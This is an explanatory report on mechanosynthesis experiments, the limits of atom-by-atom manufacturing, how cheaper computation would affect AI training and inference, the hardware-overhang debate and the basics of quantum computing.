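| Place another pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% |
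| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| The same at a higher temperature | Blue and colleagues | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The hydrogen figures are less impressive than they look, because they count every attempt that removed exactly one atom as a success, even if it was the wrong atom. Barrera and colleagues report in the supplement to their paper that 20 of the first 27 successes removed the chosen atom, as did 21 of the 24 later ones. The single failure stripped hydrogen from a large area of the probe.

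To place carbon, Cowie and colleagues first use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, which leaves a reactive silicon atom on each side of a small trough. They then press the tool against this site. One end of the carbon pair bonds to silicon, the bond to the germanium breaks as the tool withdraws, and the pair settles across the trough with a silicon atom at each end. They repeated this to place nine pairs in the shape of an X. They could also add a second pair to one already in place, forming a new carbon–carbon bond and a chain of four atoms. The structures stayed intact for days, and some of the simple pairs for weeks.

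This is direct evidence against Smalley's sticky-fingers objection, at least for this reaction. It is also a reason for caution about relying on theory. As the tool withdraws, either the germanium–carbon or the silicon–carbon bond has to break. Calculations put their strengths at 5.200 and 5.139 eV respectively, which slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool, but in practice it almost always stayed on the silicon.

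The work on bare silicon gives Smalley's other argument some support. Every surface atom there is reactive, and the same push with the same tool sometimes delivered carbon and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom. Blue and colleagues could plan at most about five operations in a row before the outcome became too uncertain. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time. They used it to remove about ten atoms to form an L shape, and in another pattern they found and removed a stray silicon atom. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a cryonics website, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems, not fundamental barriers. Supporters of cryonics have a stake in the answer because they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but the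 conclusion is fair for the few reactions tested.

The success rates are still far too low for building anything large. Making two adjacent four-carbon chains takes four transfers, and at the measured rates all four succeed with probability

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70.

A rod-logic computer would need about 2.5 billion transfers of two atoms each. At a 93% success rate, about 175 million transfers would fail, and the machine would have to find and repair each mistake. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

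The structures CBN has made are also much simpler than the parts of a computer. They are short chains and pairs that lie across a surface, whereas even part of one of Merkle's mechanical gates would need over 100,000 atoms in a stiff framework.

### Who has checked the results

All of this evidence comes from one company. Merkle and Freitas, who have argued for molecular manufacturing for decades, co-wrote all three papers. Blue and colleagues state that they all are or were affiliated with CBN, which has filed patents on the work, and that their data are not public because they are part of the company's intellectual property.

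A 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, lists the hydrogen paper as submitted for peer review. In July 2026, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* still described the carbon paper as "pre-publication". Biostasis lists independent replication among the open questions.

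The identification of the products most needs outside checking. The microscope doesn't show chemical bonds directly, so the researchers compare each image with simulations of possible structures. The carbon pairs look the same when made by another method, which supports the identification. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) describes making them by stripping hydrogen from small gas molecules on silicon, but that work also comes from CBN.

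### One atom at a time is too slow

A carbon atom has a mass of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg. A rod-logic computer of 10⁻¹⁶ kg would therefore contain

10⁻¹⁶ / (2 × 10⁻²⁶) = 5 × 10⁹ carbon atoms.

A tool that placed one atom a second would take about 160 years to build one such computer and 1.6 billion years to assemble a microgram of carbon. Smalley calculated in 2001 that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of product.

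CBN's three papers don't state how quickly the tools place atoms. Each transfer involves preparing a fresh molecule, aligning it, and taking a new image after every approach, so the tools probably make far fewer than one transfer a second. For comparison, Techno-Science's *This AI builds a material, molecule by molecule* reports that an automated microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States took more than 25 hours and about 900 moves to arrange 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. That is roughly 40 minutes for each molecule in the finished pattern, even though the microscope only pushed molecules across the surface without building them into a larger one. If a tool placed one pair of carbon atoms every minute, a single rod-logic computer would take about 4,800 years to build.

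A useful quantity of rod logic would be small but still contain a vast number of atoms. One kilowatt would power about 17 billion rod-logic computers, with a total mass of 1.7 milligrams. To build them in a year, 2.7 trillion tools would each have to place an atom every second.

Making that many tips may be feasible. Barrera and colleagues etched an array of small silicon probes about 4 micrometres apart, and all the tips they examined were clean and flat. At that spacing, 2.7 trillion tips would cover about 43 square metres. Controlling them would be much harder. If an array one millimetre wide tilted by 0.1°, the tips at one edge would be 1.7 micrometres farther from the surface than those at the other, about 35,000 times the 0.05 nm steps CBN uses. Every tip would need its own height control, and probably its own way of checking the result.

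Researchers have achieved parallel operation, but without this kind of control. In 2006 a group at Northwestern University wrote patterns with 55,000 microscope tips at once, using molecules as ink. The tips moved together, and each dot contained many molecules. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a thread and joins amino acids in order. About 10¹⁸ of these molecules worked at the same time in solution and produced milligrams of product. Ordinary chemistry can make this many machines, but each one can make only the sequence already on its thread, and nobody can direct it to a chosen point on a larger object.

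Zyvex Labs, an American company founded to develop molecular manufacturing, describes a way to organise the work in stages, called convergent assembly. Tiny machines make small parts, larger machines join these into bigger parts, and so on. If every stage doubles the size, thirty stages lead from a nanometre to a metre, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. Convergent assembly makes parts easier to handle, but the smallest machines still have to place every atom.

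### Machines that build machines

If an assembler could build another assembler, the number of machines could double repeatedly. Zyvex Labs calls this exponential assembly. It proposes that an outside computer send the instructions, so the machines could not reproduce on their own as living things do.

The time to double is the number of atoms in the machine divided by the number it places per second. Suppose an assembler has five billion atoms, as many as the rod-logic computer, and places a million a second. It would copy itself in

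5 × 10⁹ / 10⁶ = 5,000 seconds,

or about 83 minutes. Fifty doublings would turn one machine into 10¹⁵ in less than three days. If the same machine placed one atom a second, the first copy alone would take 160 years. Replication therefore helps only after a single machine has become fast and reliable, because a copy with a serious fault might not be able to make the next one.

Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, using ribosomes and enzymes in water. But bacteria build with a limited set of materials and cannot make stiff carbon machinery to order, so they are not evidence that such machinery could copy itself. CBN's equipment makes none of its own parts. Chemists synthesise the tool molecules in flasks, and the silicon probes are made by ordinary etching. Each tool delivers one carbon pair, and CBN has not shown a way to reload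 it.

### Forecasts and results

The longer-range forecasts have generally been too optimistic. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that machines able to make almost any object would arrive during the 2020s, but by October 2026 the best published result was a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. Zyvex Labs wrote on an undated page that molecular nanotechnology was "almost certain to spring upon the world in the next twenty years". The page quotes a 1999 hearing, and twenty years from then would have ended in 2019. But it also lists Merkle's employer as Singularity University, which opened in 2008, so the forecast could run to 2028 or a little later.

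CBN's own project had a firmer schedule. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported a five-year, $220 million project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, including $40 million from the Canadian government. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) said that the company aimed to be the first in the world to do so. Arya, a member of the Canadian parliament, announced "the world's first nano-factory" and 469 new jobs in *innovation in nano technologies* (2019). Five years from 2019 would have been 2024, but the company published its first removal of hydrogen at the end of 2025, and in 2026 Blue and colleagues still described it as seeking to commercialise the technology.

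Outsiders had little chance to notice the delay. Damian Allis, a chemist at CBN, writes in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* that academic papers in this line of research stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place. The company's first experimental paper on molecular tools appeared in August 2025. Future Timeline (2026) quotes Allis as saying he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report the experiments.

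In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects medical nanorobots in the 2030s. Blue and colleagues give no date and describe their method only as a prerequisite for eventual products.

For a rough projection, suppose that CBN can place one carbon pair a minute in 2026 and that the combined rate of all its tools doubles every year. To build one rod-logic computer a day, it would need to work 1.7 million times as fast, which would take 21 doublings, until about 2047. Producing a kilowatt's worth of computers each day would take 55 doublings, until about 2081. A machine that copied itself in 83 minutes would double 55 times in just over three days, so any forecast of molecular computers in the next two decades depends mainly on when someone builds a machine that can copy itself.

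## What would much cheaper computation change in AI?

With cheaper computation, AI developers could train larger models, let each model reason for longer, run more copies of it and try more experiments. But each further gain takes far more computation than the last. Under a widely used formula, halving the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error takes about 90 times as much computation. More energy-efficient chips would also save little money by themselves, because electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost of a large training run. The 200-fold efficiency improvement that may remain for silicon equals only a little over three years of recent growth in training compute, and most of that growth came from higher spending.

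### A gigawatt for 100 days

The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, or 10⁹ joules per second. In 100 days, which is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, such a site uses

10⁹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁵ J.

Multiplying this by the FLOP per joule of the chips gives the most computation the site could do. Chips in a training run reach only part of their peak speed, because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers use 15–35% of the peak in the main phase of training. At 30%, and at the H100's 16-bit efficiency, the site would perform

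1.4 × 10¹² × 8.64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same electricity would go much further on more efficient chips:

| Chips | FLOP per joule | Training FLOP at 30% of peak | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
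| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 11 |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁹ | 1,500 |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit, 1,200 erasures per FLOP | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10³² | 1.5 million |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7.8 × 10³⁴ | 160 million |

The last row uses the erasure count that Davidson and colleagues assume, and the row above it uses a count closer to that of an ordinary multiplier.

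The table counts only the chips' electrical power, while a real site also powers cooling, networks and other processors. It still gives the right scale for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 30% of peak, it could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

Ho and colleagues considered a more extreme case, in which a year-long training run uses as much energy as the world consumed in 2021. They calculated that chips at the CMOS ceiling could then perform about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Silicon's physical limits therefore allow training runs far larger than anyone could currently pay for.

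### What a larger training run buys

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss measures how badly they predict it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. No model can remove the 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which falls as the model and its training data grow.

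Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and calculating the adjustment to the weight takes about four more operations. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^0.45 and D to C^0.55. The reducible loss then falls as C^−0.154, where 0.154 = 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28).

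Ten times the computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The 200-fold step from an H100 to the CMOS ceiling would remove about 56%, but a developer would also need about 18 times as much training text. That is a serious obstacle because good text is already scarce.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that scaling laws are regularities found in particular families of experiments, not universal laws. The advice based on them has changed before. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers enlarge the model faster than the dataset. Hoffmann's group later found that the two should grow at about the same pace.

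A lower loss is also not the same as greater ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen linearly since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, while training compute has grown about fivefold each year. Other factors besides training compute contributed to that gain. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was getting more from post-training, a later stage of training.

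Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the results of this training also improve with computation, predictably enough that researchers could forecast the final result of a long run from its early stages. But some methods that looked better in small runs were worse in large ones, so researchers may have to pay for large tests to choose a method.

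Cheaper computation would help research as well as the final product. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released, and they also find low shares at the Chinese developers Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%). Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If the price of computation fell tenfold, a developer could run ten times as many experiments for the same money, though somebody would still have to think of them and interpret the results.

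### Longer reasoning and more copies

A trained model can give better answers if it uses more computation on each question. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the benefit of many attempts with the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. If ten attempts compete with one more by the same model, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins ten times out of eleven and has a 400-point lead. By the same reasoning, 100 attempts have a 400-point lead over 10. Using ten times the computation to make more attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points on any task, provided something can recognise the best attempt. A single longer run is a better use of the computation only if it gains more than that. The points measure only relative quality, so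 the best of 1,000 attempts may still be wrong if the problem is far beyond the model.

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for its reasoning every time someone asks a question. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, so the models that can do them cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the progress on advanced tests has depended on using more expensive models. But the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Chip performance per dollar has improved by only about 49% a year, so most of the fall must have other causes, such as better software and smaller models.

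The kind of hardware improvement matters here. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. When the rack reads a user's prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, and the speed of its arithmetic sets the pace. When it writes the answer, one token at each step, reading the weights usually sets the pace instead. The weights take up 500 GB and the memory delivers 576 TB per second, so each step takes at least

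500 × 10⁹ / (576 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.9 milliseconds,

however fast the arithmetic is. The rack can share that reading among several hundred users. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users. With 25,000 tokens it does so at about 130, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones and the work of reading a prompt grows with the square of its length.

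After adjusting the model to match real measurements, Epoch AI estimates that such a rack generates about 400,000 tokens per second in total when prompts are short. If each rack draws about 130 kW, a gigawatt would run about 7,700 racks. Together they would generate 3.1 billion tokens per second, enough for nearly 90 million simultaneous conversations at 35 tokens per second each. With 128,000-token prompts, which are closer to what a large software project requires, capacity falls to a fortieth of that, or about 2 million conversations.

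Users would probably find work for any extra copies. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. Running more copies is not equivalent to running a more capable model, though. Extra copies help most with work that people can divide into independent parts.

### Why thinking faster is harder

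Running a million copies of a model does not make any one of them faster. Each copy has to generate its tokens in order because each token depends on the ones before it. A developer can spread one model across many chips so that each reads a smaller share of the weights, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer of the network.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, captures this trade-off in a short formula. For one user, the time per token on n chips is roughly

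2t × (√n − 1) + W/(nB),

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the memory bandwidth of one chip and t is the total delay from sending one message between neighbouring chips for every exchange. Adding chips reduces the second term but increases the first, so there is a best number of chips even if money is no object.

Llama 3 70B, an open model, has 70 billion 16-bit weights and 80 layers. With four exchanges per layer and a microsecond per message, t is 320 microseconds. A single H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read all the weights (W/B). The best number of chips is (W/(Bt))^⅔, or about 26, which gives 4.3 milliseconds per token. If memory bandwidth rose tenfold and the delays stayed the same, the minimum time per token would be 1.6 milliseconds, only 2.6 times as fast. Faster arithmetic would make no difference, because for a single user the chips spend more time reading weights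 than calculating.

The limits are tighter in Erdil's full model, where each calculation takes about 4 microseconds to start and each exchange takes about 6.8 microseconds. Over 320 exchanges, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to about 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. He estimates that at a fixed cost per token, each new generation of NVIDIA chips up to the H100 raised the speed by only about 25%.

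Developers can use spare arithmetic to get around part of this. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, then a batch of g guesses yields on average

(1 − a^g)/(1 − a)

tokens per step. Erdil takes 80% as a typical acceptance rate. Even an unlimited number of guesses would then yield only five tokens per step, so cheap arithmetic can buy at most a fivefold increase in speed this way.

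The hardware improvements considered so far would therefore help some uses of AI much more than others:

| Use of computation | Main limit | Hardware that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs and more experiments | Arithmetic, then links between chips | Efficient transistors, reversible logic |
| Reading long prompts | Arithmetic | The same |
| More copies, or many attempts at one question | Memory bandwidth and capacity | Memory stacked on logic, computing inside memory |
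| A longer chain of reasoning | Sequential steps and memory bandwidth | Stacked memory, shorter connections |
| Faster thought | Delays in each sequential step | Shorter connections, fewer chips per model |

Reversible and molecular computers save energy by running slowly, so they would suit large training runs and running many copies of a model in parallel, but would do little to speed up a single line of thought. They might be fast if an entire model fitted into a tiny volume, because signals would travel much shorter distances.

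### Electricity is the smaller bill

A one-gigawatt data centre uses 2.4 million megawatt-hours in 100 days. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a plausible industrial price, the electricity costs about $170 million. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a 1.1-gigawatt data centre at $35 billion, or about $1.7 billion per gigawatt for every 100 days if spread evenly over five years. Electricity is then about 9% of the combined cost, so a chip that used no energy but cost as much as today's would reduce the total by no more than that.

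Better efficiency would let the owner of a gigawatt site run more chips on the same power supply, but the owner would still have to buy them. Filling the site with 200 times the computing capacity would cost more than $6 trillion at today's price per operation, while the whole industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The price of chips would therefore limit computing capacity before their energy efficiency did. If performance per dollar rose 49% a year, it would take about 13 years to increase 200-fold.

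Conversely, if chips became 200 times cheaper without becoming more efficient, developers who wanted to use 200 times as many would need 200 gigawatts. To make computation abundant, a technology has to be cheap both to manufacture and to run, so the hopes for atomically precise manufacturing depend as much on producing computers cheaply as on making them efficient.

### Where the growth has come from

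So far, developers have expanded mainly by spending more. Epoch AI's estimates, most of them from October and November 2026, show how much faster spending has grown than the chips have improved:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times |
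| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |

Multiplying the growth in cost (3.5) by the growth in performance per dollar (1.49) gives about 5.2, which nearly matches the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the increase and better performance per dollar for one quarter. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

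Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. In logarithmic terms, about 41% of the growth came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips.

Chips have become faster partly because they use shorter numbers, but chipmakers cannot keep shortening them for long. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI. More recently, chipmakers have improved memory and the links between chips faster than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold.

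Other sources of growth are also running out. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that, rather than start a very long training run, a developer would do better to wait for better ones. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Training time has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and without that increase the fivefold annual growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. Spending cannot triple every year for much longer either, since the leading companies would soon be buying most of the world's AI chips. Better hardware will then have to supply more of the remaining growth.

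### Software, chips and power

Effective compute is computation counted together with the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles even though the hardware is the same. Davidson and colleagues use this measure to compare how far software, chips and chip production could each go before they reach physical limits:

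| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology, with CMOS | about 2 |
| Chip technology, near the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| Production of chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Production of chips, with all the energy of the Sun | about 9 more |

The estimate for energy production starts from the 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity that AI chips used in early 2025. It assumes that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion. These figures are physical limits and don't account for whether anyone would want to cover so much of the planet with solar panels.

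Their figure for software is less certain. They estimate that a person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. They assume that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train and treat it as comparable to a person, which makes AI training 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is probably not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

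OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Its training compute isn't public, but 10²⁹ FLOP is about 26 times what the largest known data centre could perform in 100 days at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed. If the calculation starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, the gap to human learning is 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the estimate of how much software could still improve falls to about 11 orders. Chips have 4.4 orders left before the Landauer limit if an 8-bit operation erases 1,200 bits. On these lower figures, software still has more than twice as much room to improve as chips, but the comparison assumes that a model trained with Grok 4's compute roughly matches a person.

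Software improvements also reach users sooner than hardware improvements, because a developer can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so cheaper hardware would probably speed up software progress too.

### Did human-level AI have to wait for brain-sized computers?

An older way to forecast AI was to estimate how much computation the brain performs and when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate in 1998. He estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. Because the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, he put the figure for the whole brain at about 10¹⁴. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s and argued that AI had made slow progress because researchers' computers were far too weak.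 At about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the number of signals that pass between neurons to estimate that the brain performs up to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ lies between these two estimates.

| Estimate | Operations per second | First supercomputer to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2005 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2013 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 2018 |

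None of these supercomputers produced human-level AI, so hardware alone was not enough. Moravec's forecast is still defensible, because he was writing about machines that AI researchers could afford to use every day. A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, ten times his estimate. It came out in 2022, the same year as ChatGPT, and the rapid progress since then fits his forecast for the 2020s fairly well.

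By late 2026, systems on ordinary silicon chips do work that once required trained specialists. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The systems' abilities remain uneven. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Machines therefore did not become human-like all at once when hardware matched the brain.

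The forecasts also assumed that thinking would demand the most computation. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs at most about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes after a short prompt. At 35 tokens per second, that is 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about a seventh of Moravec's estimate for the brain and less than a thousandth of Kurzweil's. Training an AI, however, takes far more computation than human learning. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the computation that Davidson and colleagues attribute to a lifetime of human learning, and a gigawatt of H100s could do the computation of 3,600 such lifetimes in 100 days.

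No present system matches people at everything, so full human-level AI may still need as much computation as a brain. Even that would be no reason to wait for new kinds of hardware, because the largest data centre already performs about 15,000 times as many operations per second as Bostrom's upper figure for the brain.

### Would a sudden fall in price cause a jump?

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software for them. The owners could then switch their machines to the new software, and there would quickly be many powerful systems instead of one. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the change is more gradual. People also use the term more loosely. A discussion of the LessWrong post *Taboo "compute overhang"* lists several other meanings,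 including that small groups far from the leading laboratories might make the breakthrough, or that developers would soon find ways to run a new system on much less hardware.

An AI developer could gain some computation today by taking a larger share of existing capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer that took over all of the world's capacity would have three to five times what those three used, which equals about a year's growth in the computation used for training runs at the recent rate.

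A new technology that suddenly made computation 1,000 times cheaper would have a larger effect. Developers could run more copies of existing models and let them reason for longer almost immediately, because the software is ready, but a larger model would take months to train. By Hoffmann's formula, 1,000 times the training compute would remove about 65% of the reducible loss but require 44 times as much text. Developers would reach the same amount of computation in 4.3 years anyway if it kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. The claim is therefore plausible in principle, and the jump could be worth several years of progress.

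It is more doubtful that the price could fall so suddenly. Factories take years to equip for a better chip, and Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI also argues that investors will not scale up compute a thousandfold in one step, because the cost would be enormous and the returns are deeply uncertain. That is a strong objection to a jump in spending, but it is much weaker if the price falls, because investors could then buy the extra compute for no more than they spent before.

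There is also little historical evidence for overhangs. A post on the AI Impacts blog looked for examples in other technologies and concluded there were none. One reader replied that AI may be different because progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not AI research continues.

The disagreement matters for policy because some people have cited the overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. If the most advanced systems always need most of the available hardware, they argue, no single breakthrough can release thousands of them at once. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* describes this argument and calls racing suicidal, because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*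 doubts that developers who paused would fully catch up afterwards, because they would forgo the feedback loops by which larger training runs speed up later progress. It also asks how much worse it would be to make two years of progress in a single jump than to make it gradually. The answer depends partly on whether researchers need access to powerful models to learn how to control them.

Of the technologies considered so far, only self-copying molecular factories could make hardware cheap quickly enough to cause such a jump. Improved transistors, stacked memory and reversible silicon would have to come from conventional factories, so developers and governments would have years of warning.

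## Which problems does a quantum computer solve faster?

Quantum computers have a large known advantage on two kinds of useful problem: simulating quantum systems such as molecules, and breaking the encryption that protects much internet traffic. They also have a smaller, quadratic advantage at searching through possible answers, which applies to far more problems. But a quantum computer's steps are so slow that it would often have to run for months or years before a quadratic advantage made it faster overall. As of late 2026, no quantum computer has conclusively beaten ordinary computers on a problem of practical importance.

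### How interference works

The simplest example of interference uses one qubit and one operation, the Hadamard gate. It turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A measurement after one gate returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.

If the qubit starts as 0 and goes through the gate twice without being measured in between, it can reach 1 by two routes. The route where it stays 0 at the first gate has amplitude 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2. The route where it becomes 1 at the first gate has amplitude 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2. These amplitudes cancel, while the two routes to 0 each have amplitude 1/2 and add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to end as 0. Two coin tosses can't do this because probabilities are never negative and so can't cancel. Measuring the qubit between the two passes prevents the cancellation and makes the final result random.

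A quantum computer can apply a function to a superposition of all 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs in one pass, which produces a superposition of every input paired with its output. But measuring this superposition returns only one random pair, which an ordinary computer could also produce by picking a random input and calculating its output.

A useful quantum algorithm has to cancel the wrong answers without knowing in advance which ones they are. In *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn that most real-world problems lack the specific mathematical structure this requires. They advise researchers to start from the known quantum algorithms and look for problems that fit them.

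### Simulating quantum systems

The equations of quantum mechanics explain chemistry in principle, but the physicist Paul Dirac complained that they were too complicated to solve for more than a few electrons. More than fifty years passed before Feynman proposed using a quantum machine to solve them (Eisert and Preskill, *Mind the gaps*, 2025).

A group of n particles with two states each has 2ⁿ amplitudes. An ordinary computer that stores each amplitude in 16 bytes needs 18 million gigabytes for 50 particles, and every extra particle doubles the figure. A quantum computer can represent the same group with n qubits. It simulates how the particles change over time in four steps:

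1. It puts the qubits into the starting state of the particles.
2. For each pair of particles that affect each other, it applies a gate that imitates their interaction over a very short time.
3. It repeats the second step until it has covered the period of interest.
4. It measures the qubits.

If only neighbouring particles interact, the best quantum simulation methods need a number of gates that grows only slightly faster than the number of particles times the simulated time. Each run gives one random result, so estimating an average to within about 1% takes some 10,000 runs. Even with these repeated runs, the quantum computer is exponentially faster than any classical method that tracks every amplitude.

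There is also a theoretical reason to think that no ordinary computer can simulate every quantum system efficiently. Eisert and Preskill explain that any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently can be turned into the simulation of some quantum system. An ordinary computer that could simulate all such systems efficiently could therefore do everything a quantum computer can, including breaking encryption. Most experts doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't. The argument relies on specially constructed systems, so it does not show that any particular molecule is hard to simulate.

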